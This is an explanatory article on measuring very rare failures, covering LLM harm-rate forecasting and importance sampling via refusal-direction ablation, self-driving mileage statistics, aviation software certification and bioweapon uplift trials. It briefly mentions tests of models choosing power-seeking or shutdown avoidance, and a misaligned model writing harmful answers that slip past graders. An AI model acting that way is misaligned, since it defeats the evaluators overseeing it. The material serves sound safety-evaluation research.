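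Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, for deployments of up to 10,000 prompts. The researchers also asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under system prompts for different jobs. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

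The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests. Extrapolating from a few thousand tested prompts to billions of uses is a jump of about a million-fold. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but checking it would require the enormous test the method is meant to avoid.

### Making harm common and correcting for it

The 2025 method needs the probability for each prompt, and sampling enough answers to find it is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce that cost with *importance sampling*, an established technique for estimating rare events. They sample answers from an altered model that gives harmful answers often, and count each harmful answer according to how much less probable it is from the original model:

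estimated harm rate = (1/k) × sum of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers, h(xᵢ) is 1 if the grader marks answer xᵢ as harmful and 0 if not, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives that exact answer, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the altered model does.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000. Evaluators would see no harmful answers in 500 ordinary samples 95% of the time. Suppose the altered model makes every harmful answer 5,000 times as probable, so half of its answers are harmful. The evaluators see about 250 harmful answers in 500 and count each as 1/5,000. The total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, the original model's rate.

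Angell and colleagues alter the model by partly removing a direction associated with refusing from its internal activity as it writes. They find this direction by taking the average difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. A model altered too strongly would write harmful answers that the original never would, so they blend its word probabilities with the original's and can switch to the original after the first few words. They choose the strength of each adjustment with a search on a tenth of the prompts.

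The method matched the results of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in two of the models. But the reference rates came from 10,000 direct samples per prompt. If only one of those answers was harmful, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800. The paper also gives much lower estimates, including 1 in 200 billion for one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, which 10,000 samples can't confirm.

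Liu and colleagues tested the method in October 2026 against their own alternative. For three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, the method's estimates were 31% too low, 44% too low and 129% too high. None of these harms was very rare, and the lowest rate was 1 in 400. They also tried the method on a much smaller model that writes children's stories, using a prompt that leads to a toxic story about 1 time in 80,000. The average of 40 runs was close to the true rate, but the standard deviation between runs was more than twice that average. Direct sampling with the same number of stories (14,336) would have had a slightly smaller standard deviation, so altering the model seems to have had no benefit on this prompt.

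### When the altered model misses a route to harm

Estimates can vary this much when the altered model makes some harmful answers common and leaves others rare. Suppose the original model reaches a harmful answer by two routes, each 1 time in 20,000, for a total of 1 in 10,000. The altered model takes the first route half the time and the second only 1 time in 100,000. In 199 out of 200 tests with 500 answers, evaluators don't see the second route, and they estimate the harm rate at about 1 in 20,000, half the true value. In the remaining test, the second route appears, and that answer counts as 5 harmful answers instead of a small fraction of one, which raises the estimate to about 1 in 100. The estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, even though almost every individual estimate is wrong.

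If the second route accounted for 99% of the harm, the usual estimate would be 100 times too low. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the samples may not reveal this problem, because the altered model rarely produces the answers that would expose it. Blending in the original model makes every answer possible, but an answer can still be too improbable to appear in 500 samples.

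The problem is worse for long answers because the correction for an answer is the product of one ratio per token (a word or part of a word). If the two models differ by 1% on every token in the same direction, the correction is a factor of 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that do not reason at length before replying, so their results provide little evidence about AI agents that work for hours.

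Yang and colleagues retrain the altered model with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. They tested this method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in the small model GPT-2, 95% of their estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the independent estimates, on average. Many of the events were simple, such as the appearance of a particular word, and guiding a model towards every form of dangerous advice is harder.

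### How far below the limit an estimate has to be

If an estimate may be wrong by a factor of F, it can support a pass only when F times the estimate is below the harm threshold. With a threshold of 1 in a million and a possible tenfold error, the estimate has to be below 1 in 10 million to support a pass. An estimate above 1 in 100,000 supports a rejection. If the estimate falls between these values, the evaluators need more evidence.

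A tenfold margin is still too small for the 2025 method. Suppose a system is at the threshold, and evaluators pass it if the forecast is below a tenth of the threshold. The false-pass rate is then the share of forecasts that are more than ten times too low. In the 900-to-90,000 setting, 14% of forecasts were more than ten times too high or too low. If about a third of those were too low, as a third of all forecasts were, the false-pass rate is about 5%. Across all settings it is about 10%, and it could be as high as 28% if most of the large misses were underestimates. If evaluators used the average error, 50-fold, as the margin, they would pass the system only if the forecast was below 1 in 50 million.

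The margin must also match the quantity that the threshold limits. The 86% figure is for the worst prompt, but most of the thresholds so far limit a rate over many uses. The forecast of at least one harmful answer is the closest test of such a rate, and it was off by about 20-fold on average when the researchers started from 1,000 prompts.

Many good systems would fail with margins this wide. The hospital's limit is 1 serious error in 1,000, so with a tenfold margin it would need an estimate below 1 in 10,000. The good system with a rate of 1 in 5,000 would fail even if the estimate were exact. The hospital can test that system directly on 6,300 questions and pass it 87% of the time, so it has no reason to use a forecast. Forecasts become useful when the threshold is so low that direct testing is impractical, a problem that makers of cars and aircraft also have.

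An estimate of zero needs care because it passes with any margin. In the story test by Liu and colleagues, Angell and colleagues' method returned zero in about 11% of runs, although the true rate was 1 in 80,000. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that some other methods' estimates also fall to zero for the rarest events. They recommend deciding in advance how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate, because that determines which method is best. In their tests on small models, a method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized heavily, and a less biased one usually did better when both errors counted equally. The method that tends to overestimate is probably the better choice for a catastrophic harm.

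### The grader

Grader errors affect both methods, as they did the tests of medical chatbots. If the true harm rate is 1 in 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, the estimate will be 11 times the true rate unless experts check the flagged answers. If the grader misses a whole category of harm, neither method can estimate its rate. Angell and colleagues add that a capable, misaligned model could write harmful answers that escape detection.

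The definition of harm also has to stay fixed. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story to include milder ones and reused the old samples, the error of Angell and colleagues' method grew from 3% to 58%. The altered model had been tuned to produce the original kind and rarely produced the milder ones. If the pharmacists added a new kind of serious error to their list, the evaluators would need new samples.

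### The prompts people will use

Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. Small changes in wording often shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For example, rewording one request about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about other wordings.

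They then used estimates from 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This combines the two methods, using importance sampling to estimate the probability for each prompt. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the second group also had versions in the first, whereas real users will ask things that nobody has tested in any wording.

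Developers can make tests more like real use by replaying past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI takes recent conversations with identifying details removed, has the new model write the next reply, and estimates how often it misbehaves. After release, the company can compare the estimate with the actual rate. This method removes much of the mismatch between test prompts and real ones, but each replay still counts as only one test case, so it has little power to measure very rare harms.

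Outside evaluators usually lack the conversations and internal access that Angell and colleagues' method requires. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate rare behaviour from a model's answers alone, using prompts generated by a fixed mathematical procedure. They tested for extremely long or repetitive answers, and in some cases needed only 200 evaluations. They warn against treating their probabilities, which apply to the generated prompts, as rates in real use. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling to concentrate on prompts likely to cause failures. It reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, but its method must also start from a defined set of prompts.

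### The shape of the tail

Extrapolation works only if the most dangerous prompts in use continue the pattern of the most dangerous prompts in the test. Suppose 1 prompt in 100,000 uses a trick that succeeds 19% of the time, and every other prompt has a 1 in a billion chance of a harmful answer. The overall harm rate is about 1 in 530,000, and nearly all of it comes from the trick. A test with 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of including no prompt that uses the trick. In that case, the test's average would be about 1,900 times too low, even if its estimate for every prompt were perfect. The fitted line wouldn't correct the error, because the other prompts contain no evidence of the trick.

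Attackers look for such tricks and share the ones that work, so a prompt that is rare one week can be common the next. Jones and colleagues did not test for these changes, but they suggest continuing to measure the most dangerous prompts after release and refitting the tail as new prompts arrive. This could show a developer that the risk is rising before the first harmful answer appears.

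## Self-driving cars and aircraft: failure rates too low to test directly

Long before AI developers, makers of cars and aircraft had to deal with failures too rare to observe in tests. Both industries based the threshold on information from outside the test. People usually judge self-driving cars against human drivers, while aviation regulators worked out a limit for aircraft from past accidents. A test case here is one mile driven or one hour flown.

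### The mileage needed to match human drivers

In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive to show that it was no worse. They used the clean-result formula:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

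A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would pass only if nobody died in a crash along the way. At the human death rate, the fleet would average three deaths. With a 20% lower rate, it would average 2.4 and pass only 9% of the time. Even with an 80% lower rate, it would fail almost half the time, like the hospital's good dosage system.

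To show that the fleet is actually safer than people, evaluators have to allow for some deaths and compare the two rates. Kalra and Paddock used this formula:

n = λ₁ × ( (z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁) )²

Here λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ is the fleet's. z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence in a one-sided test, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. If the fleet is 20% safer, λ₁ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and n is 11.3 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars 518 years. The test must be able to distinguish the roughly 99 deaths the fleet would have over that distance from the roughly 124 that human drivers would have. If the fleet is only 5% safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

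More common harms need far less driving.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no such outcome, to show the fleet is no worse | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock point out that the human rate is uncertain, because drivers leave many crashes unreported, and that it changes over time. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. These figures don't account for that uncertainty, and including it would increase the required mileage.

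A looser standard would reduce the required distance. Suppose a regulator would accept a fleet up to 20% worse than human drivers, and the fleet is actually 20% better. The gap between the limit and the fleet's true rate is then twice as wide, so the test needs a quarter of the distance, about 2.8 billion miles. The 20% allowance is a non-inferiority margin like the FDA's, and someone would have to justify it to other road users.

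### Which harms Waymo's mileage can measure

The driverless taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is almost exactly RAND's minimum, but the company's data support much firmer conclusions about injuries than about deaths.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) described 6.1 million miles with a trained operator on board as enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions. The driverless record now covers serious harm too. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer that set off an airbag, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death than expected from human drivers over the same distance. The last figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95% interval for that reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, so three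 crashes are enough for a firm conclusion.

There is less data on some types of crash. Waymo's cars were in 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected, and the company does not consider the difference statistically significant.

Waymo also says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. An independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, helps to show why. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had a 33% chance of no fatal crashes over the same distance.

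At that human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo could claim a statistically significant improvement only if its cars had been in at most one. A fleet with 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would meet that condition only about two-thirds of the time.

These miles also come from several versions of the software. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a new version would need more than a year to cover 275 million miles, and the company would probably have replaced it by then. Waymo pools data from the different versions to measure its overall effect on safety. To decide whether a new version is ready, it relies on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable. The crash data then serve as a check on that decision.

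### Which human drivers?

Waymo compares its cars with all drivers on similar streets in the same areas, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. This is a suitable comparison for measuring how Waymo changes road safety today, but it sets a low standard for the car itself. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) recognised this and proposed comparing the car with a competent, safe driver instead.

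The stricter standard would lengthen RAND's test. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If we leave out those crashes and assume drunk drivers cover few of the miles, the human death rate falls to about 0.64 per 100 million miles, and the distance the cars must drive without a death rises from 275 million to about 466 million miles. Waymo compares its cars with an attentive, sober driver in simulated collisions, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

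Location matters even more. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes, which raises its benchmark by 47%. Much of the rest is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous, whereas the IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues covers the wider urban area. The two analyses also count Waymo's own crashes differently, since Teoh and colleagues included only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer.

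For crashes of all severities, Teoh and colleagues found a rate 68% lower than for human drivers overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher, but that result is based on two crashes.

Waymo's adjustment for location is reasonable, because a taxi that works downtown should be compared with other cars downtown. The correction for unreported crashes is less certain, since it applies a national estimate to individual cities. Without it, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74% instead of 82%.

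In an earlier, smaller sample, the size of Waymo's advantage depended heavily on which human drivers it was compared with. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles in San Francisco. Uber drivers had 15.5, and two other estimates for ride-hail drivers were 36.2 and 50.5. Waymo's crash rate was therefore between 9% and 72% lower than that of human drivers. Its rival Cruise had about 60 crashes per million miles, more than any of these benchmarks.

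Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human drives an older car, so the comparison may mostly measure the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data greatly weaken this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Waymo collaborated on the study with the insurer Swiss Re.

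Empty taxis may also bias the comparison, because they have nobody inside to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their sample. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the improvement.

Most of the remaining crashes involve another driver hitting a Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag and found that another vehicle had rear-ended the Waymo in 48 of them. Leaving those out would make Waymo look safer than it is, because a car that stops in odd places can cause such crashes without being legally at fault. Both Waymo and IIHS count them.

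Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which can show that a smaller share of a company's crashes happen at intersections, but not whether its cars crash less often than people do. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the president of IIHS warns that the current data collection system is inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

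### Does waiting for proof cost lives?

If self-driving cars are already safer than people, each year of delay leaves people doing driving that the cars would do more safely. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), which announced a later RAND report, makes this case. The report compared releasing cars slightly safer than people with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early release prevented more harm. More than 35,000 people died on US roads in 2015. If self-driving cars did a tenth of the driving and were 20% safer, each year of delay would mean about 700 more deaths.

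One objection is that this calculation assumes the cars are safer, which is what the test is supposed to establish. If they were 20% more dangerous, the same decision would kill about 700 more people a year. Cruise and Waymo had very different crash rates in the same city, so one company's record can't show whether another's cars are safe. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that public anger over an early crash could stop the whole industry. Teoh and colleagues describe two crashes that shut down individual programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

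A company can avoid much of this dilemma by starting with a small fleet. If the cars were twice as deadly as human drivers, a 275-million-mile trial would lead to about six deaths, compared with three if humans drove the same distance. The extra deaths would be serious but few compared with the number of people killed on the roads each year, and the company would notice a high rate of nonfatal injuries long before the trial reached that distance. Kalra and Paddock recommended such pilot studies, along with regulations that change as evidence comes in.

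The approach works for cars because one crash kills few people. Lohn (2020) notes in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that it is less useful for nuclear power plants, where a single failure can affect a much larger area. An airliner can carry hundreds of people, so aviation regulators also want strong evidence before an aircraft carries passengers.

### One failure in a billion hours

Under the rules for large aircraft, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as no more than about one in a billion flight hours. European guidance on the rule, AMC 25.1309, explains where the number came from. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators reasoned that a new design should do no worse, so they limited serious accidents caused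 by all systems combined to one per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them.

The limit therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. The guidance calls the figure of 100 arbitrary, and a modern aircraft with more complex systems might have more types of failure. But the limit was based on the harm that people had experienced and tolerated, not on what was easy to test.

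Confirming a failure rate this low takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, according to the clean-result formula. A thousand aircraft flying around the clock would need about 340 years to fly that many.

In 1993 two papers explained why software makers had no faster alternative to direct testing. Butler and Finelli, of NASA, considered several candidates in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is to fix errors as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. But as the software improves, failures become so rare that collecting enough of them to extrapolate to one in a billion takes about as long as direct testing.

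Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the other versions can outvote any one that fails. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if the second version shares 1% of the first one's failures, they fail together once in 10 million hours, 100 times the limit. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested independence by running 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different programmers found the same cases difficult. Butler and Finelli argued that showing that versions fail independently, to the level aircraft need, would take as much testing as showing the reliability of the whole system.

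Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what a clean record says about the future. If engineers start with no information about the failure rate and see no failures in T hours, the probability of another t hours without a failure is:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is one-half, and the chance of a billion is about one in a million. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the engineers would need to have already observed a billion. They could start with better information, such as the record of similar software or a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Littlewood and Strigini examined these sources and concluded that, even combined, they did not come close to supporting a claim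 of one failure in a billion hours.

### Evidence from design

Aircraft makers use *design assurance* for software instead of trying to measure such low failure rates. They follow stricter development procedures for software whose failure would do more harm. The standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, has 71 objectives for the most critical level and 26 for the least critical level that has any. At the top level, for example, engineers must show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

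These procedures find and prevent errors, but nobody has shown that following them produces a failure rate of one in a billion. Lohn reports that, according to the standard, engineers can't quantify the likelihood of a software error as they can that of a random hardware failure. The procedures also suit conventional software better than neural networks. A programmer decides in advance how conventional braking software will respond to its sensors, and a reviewer can check that decision in the code. A neural network learns its response in training, so the code contains no such decision to check.

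Engineers add redundancy so that one fault doesn't bring down the aircraft. The rules don't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable. Backups are most convincing when they work differently from the system they back up, such as a mechanical control behind an electronic one, because two copies of a program contain the same errors.

Evidence from design can also make a modest amount of testing more useful. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a system fails once in a billion hours, but see a 1% chance that a serious design error makes it fail once in a million. That 1% chance raises the expected failure rate to 11 times the limit. After 3 million hours without a failure, the chance of the serious error falls to about 1 in 2,000, and the expected failure rate falls to 1.5 times the limit. But if the possible error would cause one failure in 100 million hours, the same test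 barely changes the engineers' view. Testing can therefore rule out gross errors, but confidence that there are no smaller ones has to come from the design.

### Safety integrity levels

Several industries sort systems into *safety integrity levels*, each corresponding roughly to a tolerable failure rate. The table lists the rates Lohn gives for three standards and adds the number of failure-free hours needed to confirm each rate.

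| Tolerable failures | Aircraft software | Cars (ISO 26262) | General standard (IEC 61508) | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion hours | A | | | 3 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | | D | 4 | 300 million |
| 1 in 10 million | B | B and C | 3 | 30 million |
| 1 in 1 million | | A | 2 | 3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | C | | 1 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | D | | | 3,000 |

A hundred test units could confirm a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 hours in about four months, but testing can't feasibly confirm the rates required at the top levels. Lohn cautions against treating the levels as simple failure rates, because each level also has its own design requirements.

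For cars, engineers choose the level by rating how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily a driver could control it. A fault with the worst rating on all three gets level D, and improving any one rating by a step lowers the level to C. Automation can therefore raise the requirement for the same part. A steering fault that a driver could normally correct might be level C, but it becomes level D in a car with no driver.

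Counting failures per use instead of per hour can also change a system's safety level. IEC 61508 has a separate scale for rarely used systems, where level 3 allows one failure in 1,000 uses. The pharmacists' limit of 1 serious error in 1,000 answers looks like level 3 on that scale. But at 50 questions a day, that limit allows a serious error about every 480 hours, which is too often for any level on the hourly scale.

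Lohn uses failures per hour to show how far image-recognition software was from these standards in 2020. A system that processes ten images a second would need to be 99.999997% accurate to fail only once in 1,000 hours, but the best systems were wrong on more than 1 image in 100. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because a car sees each obstacle in many successive images and one mistake rarely causes a crash. Some researchers still want regulators to certify AI against an aviation-style failure rate, a proposal covered in a later section.

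### Weighting tests by operating conditions

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, part of a mailing list discussion of RAND's figures among safety engineers, Thomas (2016) added that comparing self-driving cars with human drivers is valid only if both face the same range of conditions with the same frequency.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes a way to build that requirement into the test. Its author, Wiesbrock, gives the example of software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. The general formula is:

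overall failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here wᵢ is the share of operation that takes place in condition i, and pᵢ is the failure rate in that condition.

Wiesbrock applies the idea to driverless trains. Engineers list the features of the railway, such as types of track, signals and weather, and divide each into classes. They estimate how often each class occurs and describe how the classes depend on one another (snow is more likely in winter, for example). An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination, and the evaluators draw test cases in those proportions. The engineers should keep dividing the classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class. Wiesbrock accepts that nobody can do this perfectly, but argues that a rough model of real conditions is better than none.

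Sampling test cases in proportion to how often they occur works poorly when the most dangerous condition is rare. Suppose fog covers 1 in 1,000 hours of operation, and a train's software misses 10% of obstacles in fog but only 1 in 100,000 otherwise. Its overall failure rate is about 1 in 9,100. A proportional test with 2,995 cases would include about three in fog and would have a 72% chance of showing no failures. If evaluators instead set 300 of the 2,995 cases in fog, they would expect about 30 failures in those cases. Multiplying that 10% failure rate by fog's share of operation gives 1 in 10,000, close to the true overall rate.

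The estimate is accurate only if the weights are. If fog is twice as common as the model assumes, the true failure rate is almost twice as high. Conditions missing from the model have a weight of zero. For example, Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles in cities with almost no snow, so that record provides very little evidence about how they would drive in a snowstorm.

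## Biological weapons trials: how much help from AI counts as dangerous

To test how much an AI system could help with a biological attack, researchers give volunteers a safe or partial version of the work, since they cannot let anyone attempt a real attack. They then compare volunteers who have the AI system with those who have only the internet. *Uplift* is how much better people perform a harmful or proxy task with the system than without it. Each participant counts as one test case. Participants need vetting, pay and sometimes a laboratory, so most of these trials are small. They are also rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with running a trial, although OpenAI had published a similar study the year before.

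### OpenAI's 2024 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of GPT-4 with 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use GPT-4 and the internet, and 25 to use the internet alone. Everyone wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. An outside specialist scored the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing whether the writer had used AI, and a second specialist checked the scores.

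Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. OpenAI tested each task, type of score and group separately, and none of the differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. If the company corrected for all 50 tests (five tasks, five types of score and two groups), each p-value had to be below 0.001 instead of 0.05. At that level, a comparison of 25 people with 25 has 80% power only if GPT-4 raises scores by about 1.1 standard deviations. Without the correction, 0.7 would be enough.

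Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was wrong for this study. It guards against researchers searching many unrelated comparisons for an interesting one, but OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction. Walsh (2024) describes this as the critics' core objection and asks whether statistical significance should be the main concern. Marcus is right about the correction, which makes a dangerous system look safer in a study of this kind.

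OpenAI also compared how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, its cut-off for increased concern. Only a 10 meant that an answer would work, but the company reasoned that scores close to 10 were worrying too. It also tried cut-offs of 9 and 10, but those comparisons showed little because very few people scored that high on four of the five tasks. OpenAI therefore seems to have chosen 8 partly because so few people in the sample scored higher.

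Marcus calls the cut-off arbitrary, but points out that on one task 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached it, compared with 1 of the 25 without. This fourfold difference is weak evidence, because if GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of the five successes would still fall in the GPT-4 group 17% of the time, and Marcus picked this task from five. With groups of 25 and a starting rate of 4%, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the rate rose to about 30%, so it could neither confirm nor rule out a fourfold increase.

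OpenAI acknowledged that it did not know how large an increase in scores would be dangerous, and called for research on that question. It also had an unusual reason to keep the sample small, since participants learn something about creating biological threats and each additional participant adds to that risk.

### Anthropic's limits

The system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, describes a longer exercise in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps.

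Anthropic concluded from its own threat analysis that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. The company considered a written plan a much weaker test than a real attempt, but used similar limits to be cautious. The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53. A smaller model, Sonnet 4, gave an uplift of 1.70. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

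Opus 4 was therefore slightly below the lower limit of 2.8, which corresponds to a score of 70%, 7 points above the group's result. If the ±13 points that Anthropic reports for each group are standard deviations, and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are standard errors, it runs from 0.8 to 7.6. Even if they are standard deviations, a trial would need about 190 people per group to show with 80% power that a true uplift of 2.53 is below 2.8.

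The upper limit, an uplift of 5, was impossible to reach because the control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4. Anthropic also gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was impossible too, since the largest possible gain was 75. A limit stated as a ratio is usable only if people without AI score low enough on the task for the limit to be reachable.

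Anthropic released Opus 4 with its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which include filters that block help with weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had not found that the model needed these safeguards, but said its policy requires them unless it has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the danger threshold. The safeguards are therefore still required after an inconclusive trial, so a small sample makes it harder to release a model without them, whereas in OpenAI's study a small sample made it easier to find no significant effect. Anthropic's approach produces more false alarms, and its filters sometimes block legitimate questions.

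Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether tests like these measure a model's potential to help amateurs develop weapons. A written plan leaves out the laboratory work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports a 2024 laboratory pilot that found no evidence of uplift but had only eight participants. All eight, including those with only internet access, did surprisingly well on the basic tasks, which left little room for AI to help.

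### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters to predict the trial's result. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and advised on its design, but did not control it.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that used harmless materials to imitate parts of a more dangerous workflow. Nobody taught them the methods, and they could try each task as often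 as they liked. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) succeeded. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI doubling a novice's chance of success or cutting it by more than half.

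Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. From pilot simulations, they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With a one-sided 5% error rate and 90% power, the formula for comparing two rates gives 75 people per group. The forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, and at those rates the trial would have had about 76% power.

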